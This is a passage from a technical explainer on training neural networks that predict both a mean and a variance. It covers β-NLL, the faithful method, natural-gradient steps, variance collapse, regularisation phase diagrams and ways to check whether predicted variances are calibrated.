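The units of y also affect the step size. At μ = 0, the mean moves by εσ²(y − μ). Measuring in seconds instead of minutes makes the error 60 times larger and the variance 3,600 times larger, so the same ε moves the mean 3,600 times as far in real time. In the mean-variance form, it moves the mean 1/3,600 as far. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, cancel much of this change in scale, but not the interference between the mean and the variance.

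Standardising the targets removes the offset and the units. The residuals are then approximately separate for predictions near the overall average, but not everywhere, because predictions still vary around zero. When the variance is correct, the mean moves by εσ²(1 + 4μ²)(y − μ), so at a standardised mean of 2 it moves 17 times as far as it would at zero.

The same formula shows that the natural form reverses one step of the feedback loop. A large predicted variance slows learning of the mean in the mean-variance form but speeds it up in the natural form, so the network no longer neglects points it has not yet fitted. Points with very little noise become the hard ones instead. In the sine example, η1 = μ/σ² would have to range from −4,000 to 4,000 for μ to range from −0.4 to 0.4, and a network needs many steps to produce outputs that large.

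### β-NLL and the faithful method

Most of the other remedies keep the mean and variance as outputs and change the gradients directly. Two of them use detaching, also called stopping the gradient. A detached number keeps its usual value in the loss, but training treats it as a constant, so no gradient passes back through it.

Seitzer and colleagues proposed β-NLL, which multiplies each example's loss by its own detached variance raised to the power β, that is, by σ^(2β). The gradients become

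(μ − y)/σ^(2−2β) for the mean

(σ² − (y − μ)²)/(2σ^(4−2β)) for the variance.

With β = 0, the loss is the ordinary NLL. With β = 1, the mean has the same gradient as in squared-error training. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5, which divides the error by σ instead of σ². In the sine example, this reduces the 800-fold difference in weight to about 28-fold, and the network fits the wave. On ObjectSlide, β = 0.5 reduced the test RMSE from 0.0192 to 0.0064.

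β-NLL costs almost no extra computation, but β is one more setting to tune, and the best value varies between datasets. It also changes how fast the variance adjusts. If the squared error is 1 and the predicted variance is 0.25, the variance gradient is −6 with β = 0 and −1.5 with β = 1, so training is slower to correct overconfidence. And because of the changing weights, the value of the loss no longer measures the quality of the model. Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring the ordinary NLL instead.

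Stirn and colleagues wanted a guarantee that adding a variance output would not harm the mean. They call a network "faithful" if its mean is at least as accurate as that of the same network without the variance output. Their loss is a squared error for the mean plus an NLL for the variance, with gradients stopped in two places:

```
function beta_nll(y, mean, var, beta):
    nll = 0.5 * log(var) + (y - mean)^2 / (2 * var)
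    return detach(var)^beta * nll

function faithful(y, x):
    z    = shared_layers(x)
    mean = mean_head(z)
    var  = softplus(variance_head(detach(z)))     # first stop
    fit_mean = 0.5 * (y - mean)^2
    fit_var  = 0.5 * log(var)
             + (y - detach(mean))^2 / (2 * var)   # second stop
    return fit_mean + fit_var
```

Detaching z keeps the variance from influencing the shared layers. Detaching the mean in the second term keeps the NLL from influencing the mean, so the mean is trained only on the squared error. The guarantee follows because the shared layers and the mean head get the same gradients as in squared-error training. If this network and one trained on squared error alone start from the same weights and are trained on the same batches, their means are identical after every step.

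The faithful method needs both changes. On the naval benchmark dataset, with standardised targets, plain NLL training gave an RMSE of 0.533, while the mean-only network and the faithful method both gave 0.0247. Replacing the mean's gradient alone gave 0.207, and shielding the shared layers alone gave 0.581. β-NLL with β = 1 makes the same change to the mean's gradient and doesn't shield the shared layers, but it gave 0.0262. Unlike replacing the mean's gradient alone, it also multiplies the variance gradient by σ². So part of the extra error on this dataset probably came from very large variance gradients passing through the shared layers.

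The main cost of the faithful method is that the shared layers have no reason to keep information that only the variance needs. Immer, Palumbo and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits rotated by a random angle. The network had to predict the angle, and they added noise with a standard deviation of 11c + 1 degrees, where c is the digit shown. The mean depends only on the rotation, while the variance depends only on which digit it is. After training, they checked how well a linear classifier could identify the digit from the network's last layer:

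| Training method | Digits identified correctly |
|---|---|
| One variance for all inputs | 52.2% |
| Faithful | 51.3% |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 69.3% |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 71.6% |
| Natural parameters with a Laplace approximation | 76.8% |

The faithful network's features contained no more information about the digit than those of a network that had no use for it. (The last method also tunes its regularisation automatically, so its lead over β-NLL is not due to the parameters alone.)

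In a smaller test, the mean depended on one input, x1, and the noise on another, x2. Two shared features should be enough. The faithful method did better with more, up to 128, because some of them then happened to carry information about x2, but the benefit depended on the random starting weights. Jordahn and colleagues saw a related failure on molecular data, where the faithful method's errors were larger on molecules for which it predicted smaller variances. They suspect missing features were the cause.

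The guarantee is also only relative to squared-error training, so if that goes badly, the faithful method does too. On rotated images of clothing, Immer, Palumbo and colleagues report an RMSE of 51.8 degrees for the faithful method, which is about what a network would get by predicting zero for every image. The squared-error fit probably failed under the training settings used, because the restrictions on the variance, which they blame, can't affect the mean. Where noise levels differ, giving noisy points less weight can improve the mean, but the faithful method gives up this benefit. On one of the gene-knockdown datasets used by Stirn and colleagues, β-NLL with β = 0.5 had an RMSE of 0.272, compared with 0.279 for the mean-only and faithful networks.

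### Training the mean first

A simpler way to keep the variance from disturbing the mean is to train the mean until it converges, freeze it and then fit the variance, as in the first two phases of Nix and Weigend's scheme. With separate networks for the mean and variance, this also satisfies Stirn and colleagues' definition of faithful. They point out, however, that someone has to decide when the mean has converged, that stopping too soon leaves errors that the variance then absorbs, and that separate networks have to learn basic features twice. In Skafte and colleagues' 2019 variant, the first half of training fits only the mean, and the second half alternates between the mean and the variance. This no longer guarantees that fitting the variance won't harm the mean, and the length of each turn is another setting to choose.

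If the variance output instead reuses the frozen layers of the mean network, it has the same problem with missing features as the faithful method. Jordahn and colleagues measured this problem on 13 prediction targets. For every target, a linear variance output did worse on the last layer than on the best earlier layer. A small neural network on the last layer closed the gap completely for ten of the 13, so that layer still contained the information for those targets, but in a form that a linear output could not use. For two targets, the gap remained, which suggests that training had discarded the information. The small networks were also very sensitive to the strength of regularisation, and some failed badly.

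### Natural-gradient steps

An ordinary gradient step depends on which parameters describe the Gaussian, as the bus example showed. A natural-gradient step corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how much the predicted distribution changes when the parameters change slightly. Despite the similar names, the natural gradient and the natural parameters are different ideas.

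For μ and σ², the Fisher information is the diagonal matrix with entries 1/σ² and 1/(2σ⁴). Multiplying the two gradients by σ² and 2σ⁴ leaves

μ − y and σ² − (y − μ)².

These are separate residuals for the mean and variance. For the bus with μ = 3, σ² = 4 and y = 5, a step of size ε moves the mean by 2ε and doesn't change the variance.

The result is the same in natural parameters, where the Fisher information is the Hessian of A. This matrix has diagonal entries 4 and 176, off-diagonal entry 24 and determinant 128. Multiplying its inverse by the gradient (−2, −12) gives (−0.5, 0), so the step adds 0.5ε to η1 and leaves η2 unchanged. This again moves the mean by 4 · 0.5ε = 2ε. Centring the targets does not change the first-order result.

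The next table shows how far a step of size 1 would move μ under each method if the method could adjust the outputs directly. It uses two points from the sine example, one well fitted (error and σ both 0.01) and one badly fitted (error and σ both 0.28).

| Method | Well-fitted point | Badly fitted point |
|---|---|---|
| NLL in μ and σ² | 100 | 3.6 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| β-NLL with β = 1, faithful, natural gradient | 0.01 | 0.28 |
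| NLL in η1 and η2, with μ near 0 | 0.000001 | 0.022 |

Training can't adjust a network's outputs directly, because they all depend on the same weights. A full natural-gradient step needs the Fisher information of the weights, a matrix with one row and one column per weight. For a layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs, that is 16,384 rows and about 268 million entries. Immer, Palumbo and colleagues derived an approximation for Gaussian heads, called K-FAC, that takes less computation because it replaces this matrix with two of size 128 × 128. They used it for their Laplace approximation and note that it could also help with optimisation. It still needs more computation and more code than an ordinary gradient step.

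One shortcut that takes little computation is to rescale only the gradients at the two outputs and then train as usual. Up to a constant factor, this is the same as using β = 1 for the mean and β = 2 for the variance. However, a single squared error is a very noisy estimate of the variance. For Gaussian noise, the estimate's standard deviation is √2·σ², so the noisiest inputs dominate the variance gradient. Seitzer and colleagues tried a close relative of this method, which fits σ to the absolute error by least squares. It gave accurate means but was unstable and underestimated the variance. The underestimate is unsurprising because the average absolute error under Gaussian noise is only about 0.80σ.

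### Is optimisation really the problem?

All these remedies assume that ordinary NLL training often damages the mean. In 2026, Jordahn and colleagues reported that they had not seen this. They compared squared error, plain NLL, the natural parameterisation, β-NLL and the faithful method on ten molecular properties, the age of people in photographs and two tabular datasets. They used the error of the mean on held-out data to decide when to stop each run.

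The predicted means were similarly accurate throughout. On the photographs, the average absolute error was 4.88 years with squared error and 4.86 with plain NLL. On a housing dataset, plain NLL was better, at 0.291 compared with 0.308. Plain NLL did worst relative to squared error on one of the molecular energies, where its error was about 7% higher (6.00 compared with 5.59), far less than the twentyfold difference on the naval dataset. The predicted variances were often far too small, but for most methods they still ranked the predictions correctly from more to less certain.

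Jordahn and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have stopped training too soon by using the NLL on validation data to decide when to stop. This is plausible because a network's variances shrink as it begins to fit its training targets closely, and a few overconfident predictions can then make the validation NLL much worse while the mean is still improving. Stopping at the lowest validation NLL therefore selects a network whose mean is not fully trained, which looks like an optimisation failure.

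This explanation fits part of the earlier evidence, since Seitzer and colleagues used the validation likelihood to choose their models on ObjectSlide and the standard benchmark datasets. But it can't account for the sine wave, where training continued for a hundred times as long as training with squared error needed. It also can't account for a similar test by Stirn and colleagues, which used 500 points, two of them isolated from the rest, and trained every method for 20,000 passes through the data. The mean-only network fitted both isolated points, while the network trained with plain NLL failed to fit one of them and gave it a large variance.

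The explanation doesn't apply as stated to Stirn and colleagues' result on naval, because they stopped training based on the validation RMSE, not the NLL. But they stopped after 100 passes without improvement, and each pass was a single update on the whole training set. A network stuck on a plateau like the straight-line stage of the sine example could easily go 100 updates without improving. Updates on the whole dataset also lack the randomness of small batches, which Seitzer and colleagues say helps a network leave such a plateau. Training may therefore have stopped before the network finished learning the means in this experiment too, though for a different reason.

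Network size probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. The failures occurred in small networks with one to four hidden layers, and Seitzer and colleagues found that larger networks and higher learning rates tended to do better on the sine wave. Jordahn and colleagues used large modern architectures, most of which can fit nearly every training point. The feedback loop needs a region that stays badly fitted while the variance shrinks elsewhere, and these networks may fit every region too quickly for that to happen. Instead, their variance collapses on the training data.

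The gradient problem may still affect large networks when some kinds of example are rare. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, study tasks such as estimating age from photographs when there are few pictures of very old people. They argue that rare examples have larger errors, so the NLL gives them larger variances and a weaker influence on the mean. To make uncertain rare examples count for more instead of less, they multiply the squared error by 1 + w·σ, where w is larger for rarer targets and σ is detached. They fit the variance with the mean detached. However, some examples may be uncertain because their labels are noisy, and the weighting then puts more emphasis on fitting the noise. They report the best results on several measures for rare targets, but their method also changes how the network learns its features, so these results don't show how much the gradient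 problem contributed.

A practical test is to compare the network with the mean-only baseline that Stirn and colleagues use, which has the same architecture but is trained on squared error. If the baseline has a clearly lower error on held-out data, the variance output is harming the mean, and β-NLL or the faithful method is worth trying. If the two errors are about equal, any remaining problem is in the variance.

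## Why can the learned variance collapse or absorb the signal?

The learned variance can be badly wrong even when the optimiser works well, because the Gaussian loss has no lowest value on a finite training set. A flexible network can keep lowering the loss by shrinking the variance towards zero at some training points, which is called variance collapse. In the opposite failure, the mean stays flat and the variance grows to account for a pattern the mean should have learned.

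### A loss with no lowest value

If the predicted mean equals a training target, the residual y − μ is 0. The squared-error term is then 0 for any variance, and only ½ log σ² remains. The last column shows the loss for a new target at the same input that is 0.5 away from the predicted mean.

| Variance | Loss at the training target | Loss at the new target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.01 | −2.30 | 10.2 |
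| 0.0001 | −4.61 | 1,245 |

When the predicted mean exactly equals the target, each hundredfold cut in the variance lowers that example's loss by 2.30. If this happens for one example in 1,000, each cut lowers the average loss by only 0.0023, but the average still has no lower limit if the network can shrink the variance at that input alone.

A small nonzero residual r keeps the loss from falling indefinitely. The loss is lowest when the variance equals r², where it is ½ log r² + ½, or −4.11 for a residual of 0.01. But this minimum drops as the mean fits better. Stirn and Knowles (2021), in *Variational Variance*, point out that the shrinking variance also destabilises training, because the mean's effective step size is proportional to 1/σ² and so grows as the network converges, when it should shrink.

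With unlimited data, the loss has a minimum because noise keeps the expected squared error above zero, but with only one target per input the loss has no minimum. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, note that a single observation gives no estimate of a variance unless the mean is already known. Estimating the variance with a network therefore requires assuming that nearby inputs have similar means and variances, and a very flexible network barely enforces that similarity.

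### Why other parameters do not help

Switching to natural parameters can't remove the defect, because they describe the same Gaussians and give every target the same density. For a target of 3 that the mean hits exactly, the three variances in the table correspond to (η1, η2) = (3, −0.5), (300, −50) and (30,000, −5,000), and the losses are again 0, −2.30 and −4.61. The loss is convex in η1 and η2, but it still falls without limit as the variance shrinks.

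The choice of parameters affects how fast the variance collapses. If the network outputs log σ², the gradient at a residual of zero is ½ however small the variance is, so each step shrinks the variance by the same factor. If it outputs η2 directly, the gradient is σ², so the collapse slows as the variance shrinks. Using an exponential link for η2 restores the constant rate.

### When the variance absorbs the signal

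Sluijterman and colleagues give a small example of the opposite failure. Half of the targets come from a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and half from one with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1. The model has a separate variance for each group but only one mean. The loss has two local minima. With the mean near 2, the second group gets a variance of about 9 and the average loss is about 0.70. With the mean near 5, the first group gets the large variance and the average loss is about −0.10. A search that starts near 2 stays there, so the model fits the whole distance to the second group as noise.

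They also trained four networks on y = x² plus noise that grew with |x|. All four had the same weight penalty on the mean network but different penalties on the variance network. With the strongest variance penalty, the network could not learn that the noise varied. With the next strongest, it learned both the mean and the variance. With a weaker penalty still, it raised the variance on the right-hand side instead of fitting the curve there, and with no variance penalty it did not learn the mean at all.

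The feedback loop in the gradients contributes to the flat mean, but the penalised loss can also favour it. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) observe in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that a tiny penalty on the mean can be enough to make a constant mean the favoured solution for a very flexible model. A horizontal line can pass exactly through one target, and if the variance is unrestricted, the loss at that point falls without limit as the variance shrinks towards zero. The likelihood therefore doesn't rule out the flat line, which the penalty favours.

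β-NLL and the faithful method protect the mean from the variance, but neither stops the variance from following the training errors down to zero.

### Mean and precision as smooth functions

Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, extend the 2023 analysis to explain both failures together. They replace the two networks with two smooth functions, the mean μ(x) and the precision Λ(x) = 1/σ²(x), and penalise each for its average squared slope. Physicists call this kind of description a field theory. It leaves out the details of the architecture and keeps only the competition between fit and smoothness. For a single input dimension, the quantity to minimise is the average over x of

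ρ·[½Λ(μ − y)² − ½ log Λ] + (1 − ρ)·[γ(μ′)² + (1 − γ)(Λ′)²].

Both ρ and γ lie between 0 and 1. ρ sets the weight of the data against the total smoothing, and ρ = 1 gives plain maximum likelihood. γ divides the smoothing between the two functions, from all on the precision at γ = 0 to all on the mean at γ = 1. In the network version, the squared weights of the two networks replace the squared slopes.

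Plotting the solutions against ρ and γ gives what Wong-Toi and colleagues call a phase diagram, with two underfitting regions (U), two overfitting regions (O) and a stable one (S):

| Region | Settings | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| UΛ | ρ near 0 | constant | constant |
| Uμ | ρ larger, γ high | flat | follows the rough size of the errors |
| OΛ | ρ larger still, γ near 1 | smooth, with large errors | matches each training error separately |
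| Oμ | ρ near 1, or γ near 0 | passes through nearly every target | almost zero |
| S | a narrow region in between | follows the main pattern | follows the noise level |

The variance collapses in region Oμ and absorbs the signal in regions Uμ and OΛ. Wong-Toi and colleagues trained networks at 22 values of each setting, six times each, on synthetic curves with 64 points and on four standard datasets from the UCI repository. They also solved the function version numerically for the synthetic curves. The regions appeared in the same order everywhere, although their boundaries differed between datasets.

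Some boundaries were so sharp that a small change in the settings took the mean from nearly flat to very rough. Near these boundaries, networks with identical settings but different starting weights could end up in different regions, some overfitting and some underfitting. The numerical solver reached essentially the same solution every time, so the variation comes from training networks rather than from the smoothed loss. The theory does not predict where the boundaries lie.

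### What the theorems prove

At a minimum, small changes to either function leave the loss unchanged. For evenly spread inputs, this gives two equations:

ρΛ(μ − y) = 2(1 − ρ)γ·μ″

ρ[(μ − y)² − 1/Λ] = 4(1 − ρ)(1 − γ)·Λ″.

The second says that the variance equals the squared error except where the smoothing holds it away. (For uneven inputs, Wong-Toi and colleagues conclude that the smoothing is weaker where data are dense. But their slope penalty has the same density weighting as the data term, so the density largely cancels.)

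Without smoothing, ρ = 1 and both right-hand sides are zero. The first equation then requires μ = y, because the precision is positive. Substituting this into the second equation gives 1/Λ = 0, which no finite precision satisfies, so plain maximum likelihood has no finite minimiser. When ρ = 0, the data have no influence and every pair of constants is a solution.

The next theorem concerns regularising only one of the two functions. Suppose the mean passes through every target and the precision is a constant C. The squared-error term is then zero, and a constant has no slope to penalise, so the loss is −(ρ/2) log C plus a fixed penalty for the roughness of the mean. This loss falls without limit as C grows, both at γ = 0 and at γ = 1. Wong-Toi and colleagues conclude that the mean and the precision both need regularisation.

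However, the same construction works for every γ in between. The penalty on the mean is still a fixed number, and the penalty on a constant precision is still zero, so penalising both slopes does not give the loss a lower bound. The theorem that a minimiser exists for all ρ and γ strictly between 0 and 1 also assumes that the precision stays below some maximum. Wong-Toi and colleagues call this assumption a mathematical convenience and say that a maximum of 2¹⁰⁰ would be enough. But the loss has no lower bound without it, and a maximum precision is equivalent to a minimum variance.

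A penalty on network weights is different because it can also penalize a large constant precision. Their networks use a softplus for the precision, so log Λ grows only logarithmically with the weights, while the penalty grows quadratically. The loss therefore has a lower bound as long as the penalty includes the last layer's bias, the constant added to its output. If the penalty leaves out the bias, the network can raise the precision everywhere without increasing the penalty.

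### Searching along one line

Testing every combination of 22 values for each setting means training 484 networks. Wong-Toi and colleagues instead search along the line ρ = 1 − γ, which takes 22 networks at the same resolution. The line runs from the corner where the mean is flat to the corner where it passes through every target. It crossed the stable region in their experiments, but this has not been proved to hold in general.

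Increasing ρ along the line weakens both penalties, but it weakens the mean's faster. Relative to the NLL, both penalties are 0.5 at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.9, the penalty is 0.011 on the mean and 0.1 on the variance, which is about nine times as large.

This agrees with the cross-validation results of Sluijterman and colleagues, in which the best penalty for the variance was about equal to the mean's or ten times as large, and never smaller. When they trained the mean and variance together from the start, choosing the two penalties separately reduced the RMSE from 2.20 to 0.47 on the energy dataset and from 8.87 to 3.31 on yacht. Training the mean first helped even more on yacht, reducing the RMSE to 1.00 with equal penalties and 0.92 with separate ones.

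The next table compares the line search with β-NLL (β = 0.5) on test data. The first four datasets are from UCI. ClimSim is a set of climate simulations with about 10 million training examples and 7,209 test examples, and the network used 124 inputs to predict one measure of sunlight. The mean error is the mean squared error, and the σ error is the average squared difference between the predicted σ and the absolute error of the predicted mean.

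| Dataset | Mean error, line search | Mean error, β-NLL | σ error, line search | σ error, β-NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.106 | 0.546 | 0.303 | 1.087 |
| Housing | 1.224 | 0.318 | 0.761 | 0.882 |
| Power | 0.035 | 0.101 | 0.034 | 0.308 |
| Yacht | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.008 | 1.328 |
| ClimSim | 0.289 | 0.377 | 0.118 | 0.322 |

The line search does better in nearly every comparison, but a low σ error doesn't mean that the variance is right. The σ error equals the mean error when the predicted σ is zero, and is about 0.4 times the mean error when the predicted Gaussian is correct. The ratio is 0.41 on ClimSim, consistent with a correct Gaussian, but close to 1 on power and yacht, which suggests that the variance has nearly collapsed there.

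The line search also had higher calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, on power and yacht. It scored 0.223 on power and 0.304 on yacht, compared with 0.029 and 0.046 for a group of six networks trained with plain NLL. But some of the plain networks predicted enormous standard deviations, and their σ error on ClimSim was 4.6 billion. The line search also had the best calibration error on ClimSim, 0.150 compared with 0.192 for the group and 0.301 for β-NLL.

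Housing shows the flat-mean failure. The targets are standardised, so a mean error of 1.22 is no better than we would expect from always predicting the average. Yet the line search had its lowest calibration error on this dataset, 0.065, so the predicted variance can match the size of the errors fairly well even when the model has learned almost nothing about the target.

The selection rule may be part of the problem. Wong-Toi and colleagues chose a point midway between the settings with the lowest mean error and the lowest σ error on the training data. A fully collapsed network has zero error on both, so choosing on held-out data would be safer. The comparison with β-NLL also depends on how well β-NLL is trained. Its mean error on housing was about 850 in the 2023 version and 0.32 in the 2025 version, while the line search's result was the same in both.

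### Priors on the precision

A prior describes which precisions are plausible before training. In Stirn and Knowles's method, the network outputs a mean and a Gamma distribution over the precision. A Gamma distribution covers positive numbers and has two parameters, a shape and a rate. The loss is the average NLL under the predicted Gamma distribution plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much that distribution differs from the prior.

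If the prior is a Gamma with shape a₀ and rate b₀, and the network is flexible enough to treat each example separately, the best average precision for a residual r is

(a₀ + ½)/(b₀ + r²/2).

The prior raises small variance estimates and lowers large ones. With a₀ = b₀ = 1, a residual of zero gives a precision of 1.5, or a variance of about 0.67 instead of zero. A residual of 2 gives a variance of 2, where plain NLL would give 4.

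Unlike most priors, this one keeps the same influence however large the dataset is, because each example has its own precision and adds its own divergence term. The method assumes that the prior has roughly the right noise scale.

In its tests on ten UCI datasets, a fixed Gamma prior never had the best likelihood, while a mixture of Gammas learned during training had the best on five. On the energy dataset, the NLL was 0.48 for an ordinary Gaussian head, 1.05 with the fixed prior and −0.49 with the learned mixture. Averaging over the precision turns the Gaussian into a Student's t distribution, which gives large errors more probability. This accounts for some of the gain, since a Student's t model without any prior reached −0.22.

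### Separate training of the variance

Detlefsen and colleagues (2019), often cited as Skafte, alternate between training the mean and training the variance. While training the variance, they treat the mean as known, so even one observation gives a variance estimate, (y − μ)². This assumes that the mean has not fitted the noise in that observation. If the mean already passes through the training targets, the estimate is zero and the variance collapses as before. Fitting the variance on held-out data avoids this.

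Detlefsen and colleagues combine alternating training of the mean and variance with other changes. Among these, they build each training batch from groups of neighbouring inputs, so that several residuals inform the variance in the same region, and reweight the examples to keep the sampling from biasing the loss. This assumes that the noise varies smoothly and that distance between inputs is meaningful, which Stirn and Knowles doubt for images. They also predict a distribution over the variance, which again gives a Student's t. When Detlefsen and colleagues tested the changes one at a time on four datasets, the batching and the distribution over the variance improved the likelihood most, so the separate training was not the main source of the gain.

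The evidence on the full method conflicts. Detlefsen and colleagues found that it performed best on 10 of 13 datasets and that an ordinary Gaussian head performed worst on all 13. Stirn and Knowles found that the full method had a worse likelihood than the ordinary head on all ten datasets they tested.

### Variance floors

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum variance. Sluijterman and colleagues use 10⁻⁶ with standardised targets, mainly for numerical stability. The loss at one point then can't fall below ½ log 10⁻⁶ ≈ −6.9, which prevents infinities, but a minimum this low doesn't prevent overconfidence. A network that predicts the minimum variance has a standard deviation of 0.001, so a new target only 0.1 away from the predicted mean gives a loss of about 5,000.

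Setting a useful floor on the variance requires outside knowledge of the smallest possible noise. If a transport company records arrival times to the nearest minute, rounding alone adds a variance of about 1/12 of a square minute, a standard deviation of 0.29 minutes. A floor at that level is easy to justify, but if the real noise has a standard deviation of 4 minutes, the predicted standard deviation can still fall to 0.29. A floor also doesn't help when the predicted mean is flat, because the predicted variances are then too large rather than too small.

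## How can one tell whether a predicted variance is right?

One target per input is weak evidence about a variance. If a bus's arrival time is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, it will be within 1 minute of its mean on about 20% of trips and more than 8 minutes from it on about 5%. Neither result on a single trip would show that a predicted σ of 4 minutes is wrong. We can therefore only check a variance over a group of predictions, and the choice of group determines which mistakes the check can find. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) note in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* that no method can learn the exact distribution at every input from finite data without strong assumptions.

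Most of the checks below use the same example, a model that predicts how many minutes late buses arrive. Half the trips are on a ring road, where the true variance is 1, and half are in the city centre, where it is 9. The predicted means are correct and the noise is Gaussian, but the model predicts a variance of 5 for every trip. The figures below are for a very large set of held-out trips.

### Standardised errors and coverage

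The standardised error of a prediction is z = (y − μ)/σ, the error measured in predicted standard deviations. If the variance is right, z² averages 1, so the simplest check is

(1/N) Σ (yᵢ − μᵢ)²/σᵢ² ≈ 1.

If the squared errors divided by their predicted variances average 4, the predicted σ is too small by roughly a factor of 2. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021) show in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* that multiplying every σ by the square root of this average gives the lowest NLL of any single scaling factor.

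In the bus example, half the trips are on the ring road, where z² averages 1/5, and half are in the city, where it averages 9/5, so the overall average is 1. The model passes the check even though its predicted variance is five times too large on the ring road and only 5/9 of the correct value in the city.

A cruder version compares the mean squared error with the mean predicted variance, ignoring which variance belongs to which error. A model that got the two groups backwards, predicting 9 on the ring road and 1 in the city, would pass because both averages are 5. Its mean squared standardised error would be (1/9 + 9)/2 = 4.56. In *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, Pernot (2023) simulated this kind of mistake by shuffling the correct variances among 5,000 predictions. The ratio of the two averages stayed at 0.98, while the variance of the standardised errors rose to 53.8.

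Coverage is the share of targets inside the predicted intervals:

coverage = (1/N) Σ 1{|yᵢ − μᵢ| ≤ kσᵢ},

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and k is 1.645 for a 90% Gaussian interval. The model's 90% intervals extend 3.68 minutes either side of the mean. They contain nearly 100% of the targets on the ring road and 78% in the city, which averages to 89%. With 100 test trips, the standard error of a coverage near 90% is 3 percentage points, so nobody would notice the missing 1%. Coverage also treats a miss of one second like a miss of one hour, and a model can always raise it by widening its intervals.

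### Quantile calibration

Coverage at one level leaves the rest of the distribution unchecked. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, call a forecast calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a share p of the targets falls below the predicted p-quantile. (The p-quantile is the value that the target should stay below with probability p.) For a Gaussian head, this is the same as requiring the numbers Φ(zᵢ) to be uniform between 0 and 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The calibration error is

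Σⱼ wⱼ(pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)²,

where p̂ⱼ is the observed share below the predicted pⱼ-quantile, and the weights wⱼ are usually 1. Dheur and Ben Taieb use the average absolute gap instead.

This check finds a problem with the bus model. Its 50% intervals contain 63% of the targets overall, with 87% on the ring road and 38% in the city. But we can't identify the cause from the overall figure, because correct variances with non-Gaussian noise can produce almost the same pattern.

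Quantile calibration can also hold for forecasts that do not depend on the input. A model that predicts the overall distribution of lateness for every trip is calibrated at every level. Kuleshov and colleagues point this out and ask that forecasts also be sharp, meaning that their variances are small.

Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, consider the definition seriously flawed. They generated data with true standard deviations between 0.1 and 1, and drew the predicted ones at random between 1 and 10. They then applied the recalibration method of Kuleshov and colleagues, which adjusts the stated probabilities to match observed frequencies. The calibration error fell from 0.5 to 0.0001, although the predicted widths were still unrelated to the noise. This happens because the error is averaged over the whole dataset,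 so intervals that are too wide offset ones that are too narrow.

### Calibration by predicted variance

Levi and colleagues instead require the predicted variance to match the squared error among all predictions that share that variance:

E[(y − μ)² | σ² = s] = s, for every s.

Since exact values of σ² rarely repeat, they sort the predictions by σ and divide them into bins of equal size. In each bin j, they compare the root mean squared error, RMSE(j), with the square root of the mean predicted variance, RMV(j). The summary is the expected normalised calibration error, or ENCE. With B bins,

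ENCE = (1/B) Σⱼ |RMV(j) − RMSE(j)| / RMV(j).

In their experiment, the ENCE was 49% for the random widths after recalibration and 2% for a network that had learned the noise. Laves and colleagues use a variant that groups predictions into bins of equal width, compares squared errors with variances in each bin, and weights each bin by its number of predictions. This variant does not divide the gap between squared error and variance by the variance, so bins with large variances can dominate it.

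The bus model has an ENCE of zero. It predicts the same variance for every trip, so all the trips belong in one bin, where RMSE and RMV are both √5. Levi and colleagues recommend also reporting the coefficient of variation of the predicted σ, which is the standard deviation of the σ values divided by their mean. Here it is zero because σ never changes, which is a mistake only if the true noise varies between trips. A model whose predicted σ varies can still miss differences in noise among the examples within each bin, and the coefficient of variation does not reveal this.

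Even a perfect model has an ENCE above zero on finite data. With n Gaussian errors per bin, its expected value is about 0.56/√n, which is 6% for 100 errors and 11% for 25. Using more bins leaves fewer errors in each, which raises the ENCE even though the model hasn't changed. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression*, suggest about 100 examples per bin as a rough guide, and at least 500 to 1,000 in total.

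### Calibration by kind of input

Calculating the mean squared standardised error separately for each kind of route exposes the bus model's mistake directly, giving 0.2 on the ring road and 1.8 in the city. Pernot uses "consistency" to mean that the predicted variance agrees with the mean squared error at each level of predicted variance, and "adaptivity" to mean that they agree for each kind of input. A constant variance that is right on average is consistent, but it's adaptive only if the mean squared error is the same for every kind of input.

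The difference also matters for models whose variances change with the input. Pernot reanalysed 13,885 predictions of molecular energies from a small group of networks. The standardised errors had a variance of 0.96 overall, and when Pernot grouped the predictions by their predicted σ, σ was within about 15% of the right size in every group. When Pernot grouped them by molecular mass instead, σ was 40% to 80% too large for molecules below 120 daltons.

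A check by input covers only the groups someone thought to test. For example, grouping trips by route would not reveal that the variances are too small in heavy rain. Small groups also give noisy results. If we test 20 groups, using a 95% range for each, we should expect one to fail by chance even if every variance is right.

The groups should depend on the inputs, not on the observed targets. Trips that turned out to be very late have large positive errors unusually often, so even a perfect model would look overconfident on them.

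### Interval width and proper scoring rules

If two models have the same coverage for every kind of input, the one with narrower intervals is more informative. A Gaussian interval has width 2kσ, so the 90% intervals in the bus example average 7.36 minutes wide with a variance of 5 everywhere and 6.58 minutes with the correct variances. But width alone is a misleading measure, because a collapsed variance gives the narrowest intervals.

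The interval score combines width and misses. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proposed it for an interval from l to u that should contain the target with probability 1 − α. Written as a loss, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) · (distance from y to the interval),

where the distance is zero if y is inside. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so missing by one minute costs as much as 20 minutes of extra width.

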